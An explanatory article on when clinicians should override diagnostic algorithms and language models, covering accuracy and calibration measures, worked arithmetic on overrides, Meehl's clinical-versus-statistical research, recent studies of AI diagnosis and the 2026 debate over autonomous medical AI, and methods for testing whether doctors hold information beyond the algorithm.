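# When clinicians should override diagnostic algorithms, and how causal explanations differ from machine predictions

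## What does it mean to override a diagnostic algorithm?

A diagnostic algorithm is any formula or trained model that turns data about a patient into a diagnosis, a risk or a recommendation. The simplest are sums that a doctor can do on paper, and the newest are large language models, which answer in prose. Most are advisory and leave the decision to a clinician, the doctor or other health professional in charge of the patient, who weighs the output against whatever else she knows. A clinician overrides the algorithm when she sees its output and then makes a final decision that departs from it.

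Regulators and health bodies mostly want clinicians to be free to override diagnostic algorithms. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) cites the World Health Organization's principle that "the final decision should remain with humans", and the European Union's AI Act, which classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires human oversight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the United States, AI tools with regulatory approval for clinical decisions typically play a supporting role. Such rules allow a clinician to overrule the algorithm, but when doing so benefits patients depends first on what the algorithm outputs.

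### Three kinds of algorithm

The oldest kind of diagnostic algorithm is the points score. The Alvarado score for appendicitis, introduced in 1986, assigns points to a few symptoms, signs and laboratory findings. The total, from zero to ten, classes the patient's probability of having the disease as low, intermediate or high. A clinician can check each item and identify any she disputes. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning* (Bašković and Pogorelić, 2026), which reviews such tools for children, reports a prospective study in which neither the Alvarado score nor its paediatric successor improved on an experienced surgeon's judgement. The score also has a large middle band that gives no clear recommendation for doubtful cases, where a surgeon most wants help.

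CheXpert, the image classifier that Agarwal and colleagues used, is a neural network that reads chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, with labels for fourteen common abnormalities. For a new image, it returns a probability for each abnormality. The image is its only input, so a radiologist who knows that the patient has had a cough for weeks has side information, a fact about the patient that the algorithm was not given. Even so, CheXpert's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the 227 radiologists in the experiment, which measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five chest specialists.

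If a doctor describes a patient to a language model, it can return a differential diagnosis (a list of the diseases that might explain the findings), usually with reasons. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) compared a language model with board-certified physicians on randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital, and described the model's performance as superhuman. It compared them at triage, at the first evaluation by a physician and at admission. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) were more reserved in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 models on 29 written cases, with Gemini 1.5 Flash at the bottom and Grok 4 near the top, and found that the models were weakest at differential diagnosis and stronger at final diagnosis. The two studies used different models and cases, so they do not really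 contradict each other.

What counts as an override depends partly on the form of the algorithm's output. A clinician who sends home a patient whom the algorithm has flagged has clearly overridden it. It is much less clear that she has overridden a language model if it lists five diseases and she settles on the third. Bašković and Pogorelić add that these models often return free text, where a score or a classifier would return a probability, and that the text can change from one run to the next. The measures that follow are easiest to apply to algorithms that give a probability or a yes-or-no answer.

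### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the algorithm flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, measured both for Google's mammography system on 115,973 British screening examinations. The algorithm's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%. Sensitivity depends on which cancers are counted, and these figures look low because the study included every cancer that came to light within 39 months, even those not found at the screening. Among only the cancers that screening found, the algorithm's sensitivity was 91.3%.

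Calibration is how closely an algorithm's estimated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an algorithm is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with an estimated risk of 10% will have the disease. An algorithm can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would keep the women in the same order, but even a woman at extreme risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. Clinicians often cannot tell whether an algorithm is poorly calibrated. Of the ten appendicitis studies that Bašković and Pogorelić appraised in detail, only three reported any measure of calibration.

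A decision threshold is the probability at or above which clinicians act. For ADNEX, the commonly recommended threshold is 10%. At that threshold, surgeons accept up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour, so they are in effect treating the benefit of operating on a cancer as nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation. When asked, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%.

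An override can reject either the algorithm's risk estimate or the threshold for acting on it. Suppose ADNEX gives a woman a 20% risk of malignancy, and her hospital's threshold for major surgery is 10%. Her surgeon may choose a smaller operation because he thinks 20% is too high, perhaps because of something in her history. Or he may accept the 20% but still choose the smaller operation because she has strong reasons to avoid major surgery and a threshold of 30% suits her better.

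A threshold can also be wrong for the service that uses it. When Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system at two London screening services, with a threshold based on images from 2016, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team changed the threshold after about two weeks. This was a silent test, so the output did not affect the women's care, but in a live service a reader who rejected many of those flags would have been correcting the threshold more than the model.

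### Rejecting a positive and rejecting a negative

A clinician can override a yes-or-no diagnostic algorithm in two ways. She can reject a positive result and decide that the patient does not have the disease. If she is wrong, the patient goes home untreated, which in appendicitis can lead to perforation, abscess and sepsis. She can also reject a negative result and continue to investigate or treat the disease. If she is wrong, the patient goes through unnecessary tests, worry or surgery.

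Germany's breast screening programme provides a large-scale example of overrides in both directions. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist had read with an AI viewer. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal and raised a "safety net" alert when a radiologist had judged an examination normal but the model rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. A further 8,032 examinations went to a consensus conference of radiologists despite being tagged normal, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses.

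Some of those 8,032 were not strictly overrides. Two radiologists read each examination, and for more than half of the women only one of them used the AI viewer, so the radiologist who raised the doubt may never have seen the tag. Whether twenty cancers are too few to justify 8,032 referrals depends on how many overrides must be right for overriding to be worthwhile.

### One hundred disagreements

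If a clinician and an algorithm disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases and the algorithm is right in 70, the clinician's first answer is right in the other 30, because there are only two possible answers. Cases where they agree don't affect this comparison, because they add the same number of right answers whoever makes the final decision.

| What the clinician does | Overrides | Right overrides | Right answers where she follows the algorithm | Total right |
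|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Always overrides | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Overrides 30, chosen well | 30 | 24 | 64 | 88 |
| Overrides 30, chosen badly | 30 | 12 | 52 | 64 |

In the third row, she overrides the algorithm 30 times and is right 24 times. Her 6 wrong overrides replace correct answers, so 64 of the algorithm's 70 correct answers remain, and her 24 corrections bring the total to 88. In the last row, she also overrides 30 times but is right only 12 times. She replaces 18 correct answers and ends with 64, fewer than the 70 she would have had without overriding.

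Suppose an algorithm is right in 70 of 100 cases, and a clinician overrides it *k* times and is right *r* times. The total number of correct diagnoses is then 70 + *r* − (*k* − *r*), or 70 + 2*r* − *k*, which is more than 70 only if *r* is more than half of *k*. So if the two kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help only when more than half of them are right. This condition doesn't depend on the algorithm's accuracy, so overrides can help even when the algorithm is better on average. But its accuracy affects how hard the condition is to meet. If the clinician picked 30 of the 100 cases to override at random, she would expect to be right in 9 of them and finish with 58 correct diagnoses. If the algorithm were right in 90 of the 100 cases, random overrides would be right only one time in ten.

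Such gains appear in real data. In the medical task that *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) analysed, doctors made errors in roughly 5.5% of cases and the algorithm in 4%. Dividing the cases between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. However, the researchers built a separate procedure to divide the cases, so the result shows that some cases were better left to doctors, but not that the doctors could have identified those cases themselves.

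The two kinds of error are seldom equally harmful, and how often an override must be right depends on how their harms compare. The 10% threshold for ovarian tumours implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless operation. At that ratio, a surgeon who rejects a negative result risks a needless operation to avoid a missed cancer, so she does good on balance if more than one such override in ten is right. A surgeon who rejects a positive result risks missing a cancer to avoid a needless operation, so she must be right more than nine times in ten. A clinician who is equally good at spotting the algorithm's mistakes in both directions could therefore help patients with one sort of override and harm them with the other. By the same reasoning, the German referrals, which found one cancer in about 400, did more good than harm if a missed cancer is at least some 400 times as bad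 as the average needless referral (a few minutes of a conference in most cases, a recall in others).

### Complementarity, automation bias and automation neglect

The 88 in the table is an example of complementarity, in which clinician and algorithm together do better than either alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes this from augmentation, in which the clinician merely does better with the algorithm than without it. In the last row of the table, the clinician improves from 30 right answers to 64 with the algorithm's help, but the algorithm alone would have been better for the patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews a randomized trial of 50 physicians in which the results fell far short of complementarity. The median score on written cases was 74% for physicians with conventional resources, 76% for those who also had the language model GPT-4,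 and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

Clinicians can fail to achieve complementarity by overriding too rarely. Automation bias is accepting an algorithm's output when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), participants made errors of commission by acting on false alerts, and errors of omission by overlooking dangerous prescriptions when the prescribing software gave no alert. They missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to alert them than when they worked without it. A 2019 review, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the algorithm classifies a case as normal. If so, clinicians are least likely to override a negative result, even though a modest success rate can be enough to justify doing so.

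Automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias, is giving an algorithm's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Agarwal and colleagues define both faults with a model in which a radiologist's belief that the patient is ill, expressed as log odds, is the sum of *b* times the evidence from the algorithm and *d* times her belief without it. An ideal reasoner has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The radiologist shows automation bias if *b* is larger than *d*, and automation neglect if it is smaller. These are tendencies over many cases, so a radiologist who generally gives the algorithm too little weight may still make a mistake by following it on a particular X-ray.

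Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), looked for both faults in more than 300 medical professionals, who recorded a diagnosis, saw simulated AI advice and then gave a final answer. When the advice contradicted them, they kept their own answer about 72% of the time. In the example above, a clinician who overrode the algorithm 72 times and caught all 30 of its mistakes would still get only 58 cases right, compared with the algorithm's 70. But in two of the six studies the simulated algorithm was less accurate than the average participant, so overriding it often may have been justified there. Whether a given rate of overriding is too high depends on which cases clinicians override. We therefore need to know whether they can pick out the cases in which the algorithm is wrong, and whether their reasons for a diagnosis, which are usually causal explanations of the illness,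 help them do so.

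## Why do some researchers want clinicians to override less?

Some researchers want clinicians to override less because they doubt that clinicians can tell when an algorithm is wrong. This doubt goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of combining facts about a person. In clinical prediction, a professional weighs the facts in her head. In statistical prediction, which Meehl also called actuarial, someone puts the facts into a formula based on what happened to similar people in the past.

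### The record since 1954

Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria were. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more so, according to the passages copied in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out a year later that the one exception rested on inflated statistics, so it should have counted as a tie.

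The clinicians often had more information than the formula used, but it did not help them. In one study, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 Minnesota students from two numbers, their high school rank and their score on an aptitude test. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, predicted the same grades. They had both numbers, further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student, but their predictions were no better than the clerk's.

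Meehl was cautious about these results. Almost all the studies involved predicting reoffending, recovery from a major psychosis, or success in education or training. None of these is diagnosis in the ordinary sense of finding a disease the patient already has. Meehl also knew little about how skilled the clinicians were, and only five studies reported results for each clinician separately, so a few good ones may have beaten the formula without anyone noticing. Some researchers had tested a formula on the same data they had used to build it, which makes a formula look better than it is.

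Later, much larger reviews also found that formulas usually did at least as well as clinicians. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine. The formula was substantially more accurate in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) cites a 2006 meta-analysis in which the statistical method did better on 52% of 48 predictions and clinicians did better on 10%.

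These counts show that formulas are seldom worse than clinicians, which is a weaker claim than saying they are usually better. Meehl thought the weaker claim still mattered because formulas cost so little to use. In a 1986 paper, he argued that it is unethical for a psychologist to forecast by a less accurate method and charge the patient or the taxpayer ten times as much for it, even if the method feels warmer. He attributed his colleagues' resistance partly to ignorance of the evidence and partly to fear for their jobs.

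### Clinicians who could see the formula's answer

Most of these studies compare clinicians with formulas, so they do not show what happens when a clinician sees a formula's output and can depart from it. Meehl reviewed one study, by Melton, that tested this. Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable formula, and the other three were more accurate, but not to a statistically significant degree. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction before making their own, they still tended to do worse than the formula alone, though this result was only borderline significant. Knowing the formula's prediction did help the weakest counsellors, who then predicted as well as the good ones.

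Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl described a medical example in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). Clinicians had to identify progressive brain dysfunction from the results of intelligence tests. A formula was right in 83% of new cases. Using the same results, inexperienced clinicians were right in 63% and experienced ones in 58%. When they also had the formula's conclusion, the inexperienced clinicians improved to 68% and the experienced ones to 75%.

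The formula improved both groups' accuracy, but both would have done better still by accepting its answer every time. The experienced clinicians reached 75%, compared with 83% for the formula alone. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, that means more than half of their overrides were wrong. They still made better use of the formula than the novices did, even though they had done slightly worse without it.

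### Why a consistent rule is hard to beat

A formula gives the same facts the same weight every time. Dawes, Faust and Meehl point out that tiredness, a recent case or the order in which the facts arrive can change a clinician's conclusion from the same evidence.

A clinician can lose accuracy by varying her diagnoses, even for a good reason. If 80 of 100 patients with identical test results have the disease, an algorithm that calls all of them ill is right 80 times. A clinician who knows that about one in five such patients is healthy may try to pick out the healthy ones, but if nothing in the results distinguishes them, she can only guess. If she calls 80 patients ill and 20 healthy, she will be right about roughly 64 of the first group and 4 of the second, for a total of about 68.

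Recht turns this into a general argument. Let *x* be the data about a patient, *p* the prediction and *y* the true outcome, and let *S*(*p*, *y*) be the prediction's score, say 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average score over *N* patients is (1/*N*) Σ *S*(*p*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ). Under Meehl's rules, predictions can use only the data, so we can split the sum into groups of patients with the same *x*. Within each group, the best prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs, and a statistical rule bases its predictions on past frequencies. Recht concludes that once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score, the statistical rule wins "almost by definition".

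The argument holds only if the possible outcomes are few, a machine can read the data, and the future resembles the past. It also shows only that some rule is unbeatable, which may not be the one a hospital has bought. Google's mammography system, for instance, needed a new threshold at the two London screening services. The argument also does not apply to a clinician who has information the algorithm lacks, because she can distinguish between patients whom the algorithm must treat as identical.

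Clinicians are often good at observing patients but poor at combining their observations. In another study that Meehl reviewed, skilled judges read notes of first interviews with clients and rated several fairly complex factors in each case. A crude formula that combined their ratings predicted the clients' later progress reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.52 in a new sample of 47 cases. When the same judges predicted progress directly from the same notes, they did no better than chance and did not agree with one another. This suggests a division of labour in which clinicians supply the observations and a formula combines them.

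Clinicians would correct some of these faults with practice if they learned promptly when they were wrong, but Dawes, Faust and Meehl argue that they often do not. A doctor who sends a patient home may never hear that another hospital admitted him the next day. If she treats a patient for a disease he does not have and he recovers anyway, she may well count the case as a success.

### The broken-leg case

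Meehl allowed for overriding a formula because of facts it leaves out. In his example, which Recht retells, a formula gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put the chance near zero. Similarly, no sensible doctor would follow a high appendicitis score for a boy who had his appendix removed last year.

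Facts like these are easy to verify and nearly enough to settle the question. Most reasons for overriding are weaker. A surgeon may feel that a boy looks too well to have appendicitis, and she may be right, but some boys with appendicitis do look well. Meehl did not deny that clinicians can notice what a formula leaves out, but he replied that once a clinician has made such a guess, "we can check up on him actuarially" by counting how often guesses of that kind come true.

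From the counts available in 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions to it, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. The three psychologists thought that clinicians might outperform the formula if they overrode it less often, but added that nobody had tested this properly.

Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, fairly objects that these studies took place in the laboratory and looked at single, discrete decisions. On a ward, a doctor who doubts a result can order another test or look at the patient again in the morning. Studies that require one answer from a fixed file leave this out. Luchins also observes that attempts to bring formulas into clinical practice have generally failed. But doctors may reject an accurate formula, so its failure to catch on is weak evidence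 about whether it would have helped their patients.

### The argument in 2026

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) make the most prominent recent case against overriding in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*. They think AI alone is likely to be better than either doctors or doctors with AI. They limit this claim to five cognitive tasks: gathering information from the patient, drawing up a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. The essay is a response to a book by the physician Robert Wachter, who calls care by AI alone medicine's "economy class" and expects the best care to come from doctors with AI.

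These researchers argue that language models already match or outperform doctors at these tasks. They expect the gap to widen, because the models are improving quickly while doctors may lose skill by relying on them. Citing data from several fields, including a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, they also claim that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together. If so, a doctor who supervises a better algorithm to correct its errors will probably make its results worse. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, quotes their forecast that superior autonomous AI will "likely be ready" for some real-world medical work by 2030.

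Two of the four authors, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, have a financial interest in the outcome. Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) notes that Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, was an early investor in OpenAI, and that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online. Neal Khosla has written that he founded it to prove that AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine. The other two are Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser and a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there.

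Emanuel explained the reasoning to Southwick using the example of an algorithm that is right 99.9% of the time. A doctor who corrects it will also introduce errors, and the better the algorithm becomes, the more likely any given correction is to be a mistake. If a doctor reviews 10,000 of its yes-or-no diagnoses, catches half of its errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers, the doctor will fix about 5 errors and introduce about 500.

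| Algorithm's accuracy | Its errors | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3,000 | 1,500 | 350 | 1,850 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 950 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 495 | 545 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | about 500 | about 505 |

The doctor is equally good at reviewing in every row. She helps until the algorithm's accuracy reaches about 91%. Above that, she does harm, because the algorithm makes so few errors that she changes more correct diagnoses to wrong ones than she fixes. At 99.9%, her review results in about fifty times as many wrong diagnoses as the algorithm would make alone.

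This arithmetic supports Emanuel only if the doctor keeps overriding 5% of correct answers however good the algorithm becomes. If she knew it was almost always right, she could save her overrides for cases as clear as the missing appendix. The evidence from 1989 suggests clinicians find such restraint difficult. Yet an algorithm that is right 90% of the time may well be more accurate than the doctor alone, and her review still removes 50 errors. Whether supervision makes results worse therefore depends on how accurate the algorithm is and how well doctors choose their overrides, and we have to measure both.

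### Language models against doctors

In April 2026, *Science* published a peer-reviewed study by Peter Brodeur and colleagues that compared a large language model with physicians on emergency patients in Boston. It first appeared as the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The study tested o1-preview, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The model and two attending physicians in internal medicine (fully qualified senior doctors, but not emergency specialists) gave second opinions on 76 patients from the text of their hospital records. Two other doctors scored the answers without knowing which came from the model, according to Narang (2026) in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*

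At triage, when the records contained the least information, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians. Its lead narrowed as more information came in, though it matched or beat the physicians at every stage. The gap between 67% and 55% is about nine of the 76 patients, which could be due to chance. The study is more persuasive as evidence that a model can work from real, untidy hospital notes, since most earlier tests used cases written up for teaching.

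Microsoft published the larger result in October 2026, also in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, makes a language model act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, question one another and consider the cost of each test. The preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes how the researchers turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters, in which the system or a doctor decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. This is closer to clinical practice than a written case that lists every relevant finding at the start.

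*Microsoft says its AI shows 'higher diagnostic accuracy' than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of these cases correctly, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors. On another 325 cases from an emergency department database, it scored 80.3% and the doctors scored 46.8%. Its tests cost an estimated one-third to one-half as much as the doctors' tests.

The doctors scored 36% when they could use textbooks and online resources but only about 22% without them, according to Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas*. Access to references therefore reduced the system's advantage from almost four times the doctors' score to a little over twice. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* adds that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, and the study did not include them. It compared the system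 with generalists working alone on cases they would normally refer.

Most of the accuracy came from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9%, so the panel added only about four percentage points, though it also cut the estimated cost by about $3,000 a case. In the emergency cases, the panel made no significant difference to accuracy or cost. A hospital could therefore get most of this performance from a general-purpose model, which makes the question of overriding more pressing than it would be if a specialised system were needed.

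Both studies support the essay's claim that AI alone can diagnose better than a doctor alone, at least from records. They don't test the essay's claim about supervision, because the doctors in these comparisons didn't see the model's answer and so had nothing to override. The trial in which GPT-4 alone did better than physicians who could use it is more relevant to that claim, but it used written cases, so it provides little evidence of what those physicians would have overridden at a bedside.

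### Replies from doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, rejects the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He also denied that performing a diagnostic test is practising medicine. The AMA has a stake in the answer because it represents doctors, and patients' preferences don't show whose diagnoses are more often right.

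The AMA makes a better argument in the framework on doctors and AI that it released with the Digital Medicine Society the same week. Southwick quotes its statement that physicians must balance competing risks and make decisions that fit each patient's "circumstances, preferences, and goals". A surgeon who accepts an algorithm's risk estimate but applies a threshold that suits his patient better has not made a diagnostic error, and a study that scores only diagnoses cannot show that he should have deferred. The AMA's argument does not support a doctor who rejects the estimate itself because she trusts her own more.

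Ranji (2026), in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, doubts that better scores for medical AI will mean healthier patients. Ranji draws on decades of attempts to improve hospital care, in which health services often measured processes, such as whether doctors followed a guideline, because outcomes are harder to measure. Some of those processes had little connection with how patients fared. Most studies of medical AI also measure processes, including whether a model names the right disease or picks the right test. In a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, a decision-support system based on a language model improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure, the trial's main outcome.

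The Kenyan trial raises problems for both sides. It shows that better diagnoses on paper may not help patients, as Ranji says. But clinicians stayed in charge throughout, so the trial tested the combination of doctor and AI that the AMA favours. Emanuel could reply that the clinicians overrode good advice. To decide between these readings, we would need to know which recommendations the clinicians rejected and what happened to those patients.

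The cardiologist Eric Topol made a related objection, which Southwick reports, that the studies behind the essay did not test real-world medicine, so its claim "remains unproven". Emanuel largely accepts this, agreeing that few of the studies took place in real clinical situations. He says a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment has held back real-world studies. He adds that nobody has good figures for how often doctors misdiagnose patients, so we do not know exactly what standard an autonomous system would have to beat.

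Adam Rodman, a senior researcher on the Boston study, does not think it supports replacing doctors. He told Narang that language models are very good at using information that a doctor has gathered and selected, but poor at much of the work of gathering it, such as examining the patient, hearing hesitation in a voice or calling someone who knows more. He would rather use the model to warn a doctor who seems to be making a mistake, and leave the decision to the doctor. The MAI-DxO test has a similar limit. A second AI program answered the system's questions from existing records, so the test did not include patients who forget symptoms or describe them badly. When doctor and model both work from the same text, they meet Meehl's condition of equal information, under which a good statistical rule is hardest to beat, but at the bedside the doctor may have information that never reached the record.

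## What can a clinician know that the algorithm does not?

A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient looks grey, hear that his pain began after a fall, or learn that he takes a drug nobody has recorded. Such facts are side information if the algorithm lacks them. Whether they justify overriding it depends on how much they change the patient's estimated risk, and on how much of that change the algorithm has already accounted for using other data in the record.

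### How much one sign changes the risk

Suppose an algorithm gives a man with stomach pain a 2% risk of appendicitis. His doctor presses on his abdomen and feels the muscles tighten. Suppose this sign appears in 50% of such patients with appendicitis and 5% of those without it. Its likelihood ratio, which is its frequency in people with the disease divided by its frequency in people without it, is then 10.

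The doctor updates the risk by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio. A 2% risk means odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying by 10 gives 20 to 98, or 20 chances in 118, which is about 17%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 men at 2% risk, 20 have appendicitis, and 10 of those show the sign. Another 49 of the 980 men without appendicitis also show it. So 10 of the 59 men with the sign, or about 17%, have appendicitis.

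Whether 17% is high enough to act on depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let *M* be the harm of missing the disease, *F* the harm of a false alarm and *p* the probability of disease. Leaving the patient alone then has an expected harm of *pM*, and treating him has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*. Treating is better when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

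If missing appendicitis is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The algorithm's 2% is below the threshold and the doctor's 17% is above it, so she should override.

The same arithmetic shows how strong a sign has to be. Raising a risk from 2% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 5.4. If the algorithm had put the risk at 30%, the doctor would need a ratio below about 0.26 to bring it under 10% and reject the positive result. A finding with that ratio is about four times as common in people without appendicitis as in people with it. Professor Glotz's broken leg has a likelihood ratio close to zero, so it outweighs almost any estimate.

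This calculation assumes that the algorithm has not already used the same evidence. Suppose a nurse had recorded tenderness in the man's lower right abdomen, and the algorithm had included it in its 2%. Tight muscles and tenderness tend to occur together, so the tight muscles now add little information. Among patients with the same recorded findings, tight muscles might appear in 60% of those with appendicitis and 40% of those without. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, the odds become 3 to 98, and the risk is about 3%. The doctor should now accept the algorithm's answer, even though her own finding is the same as before.

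If she multiplies by 10 anyway, she commits correlation neglect, treating her own evidence and the algorithm's output as independent when they rest on the same data. This mistake is easy to make because a textbook likelihood ratio usually compares everyone with the disease to everyone without it, not just the patients to whom a particular algorithm gave the same risk. The doctor may also not know which facts the algorithm used.

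### Testing doctors for side information

Nobody can measure the leftover likelihood ratio of everything a doctor notices, but researchers can check whether doctors' decisions predict what happens to patients with matching recorded data. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) did this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* for 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut. The doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home.

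The Glasgow-Blatchford Score can help doctors decide whether to admit a patient. It uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted, and runs from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted an adverse outcome if a patient needed urgent treatment in hospital to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one. They counted a decision as correct if the doctor admitted a patient who had an adverse outcome or sent home a patient who did not.

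| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate than most of these rules, but accuracy treats wrongly sending a patient home and needlessly admitting one as equally bad. The most accurate rule would send home 27% of the patients who went on to have an adverse outcome. The guideline rule, which admits everyone scoring above 1, is a fairer comparison. Of 1,000 patients, the doctors would wrongly send home about 4 and needlessly admit about 440, while the guideline rule would wrongly send home about 8 and needlessly admit about 390. On these rounded figures,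 the doctors' extra caution is worth it only if wrongly sending a patient home is more than about 12 times as bad as needlessly admitting one.

Even a doctor who is less accurate than an algorithm can have information that it lacks. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the outcome is *Y* = *X* + *U* + noise, where *X* is in the record and only the doctor can see *U*. The algorithm's prediction is exactly *X*. The doctor uses both *X* and *U* but notes only whether each is positive or negative, and her mood adds more noise. Her predictions can easily be less accurate than the algorithm's, but they contain information about *U* that no algorithm could extract from *X*.

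The test for such knowledge starts by assuming that doctors know nothing useful beyond the recorded facts, so that among patients with the same *X*, the decision and the outcome are independent. For example, a doctor might admit one of two patients who match on all nine items of the score and send the other home, and one of the two might later have an adverse outcome. If the assumption is true, that patient is equally likely to be the one admitted or the one sent home. The researchers therefore paired up matching patients, swapped the two decisions in a random half of the pairs, and counted the errors again. They repeated this 1,000 times to see how often the shuffled decisions did as well as the real ones.

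Among 1,000 exactly matched pairs, swapping the two decisions made a difference in only 44, because in the rest the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of those 44, which would almost never happen by chance. Therefore, no algorithm limited to those nine facts could reproduce everything in the doctors' decisions.

For example, the doctors may have known whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score does not include this, and the hospital's records may not either if the patient has seldom seen a doctor. But for many patients the drug is in the record, and an algorithm with access to the whole record could use it. The test shows that the doctors had information beyond the nine items, but it does not show that this information was unavailable to every algorithm. It also does not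 show whose decision to follow for a given patient, because most patients match only a handful of others on the nine items.

### Patients whom a class of models cannot tell apart

In a follow-up on the same patients, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, used larger groups. They put patients together if no model of a chosen type could usefully distinguish between them, even when their recorded data differed. The definition uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let *F* now stand for a class of models, such as all formulas of a certain kind. A group *S* is indistinguishable to within a small number α if, for every model *f* in the class:

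|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ α

Within such a group, each model's predictions are at most slightly correlated with the outcome. The group's average risk may be high or low, but the models are no further help in predicting which of its patients will do badly. If doctors' decisions are still correlated with outcomes within the group, the doctors are adding something that the models cannot.

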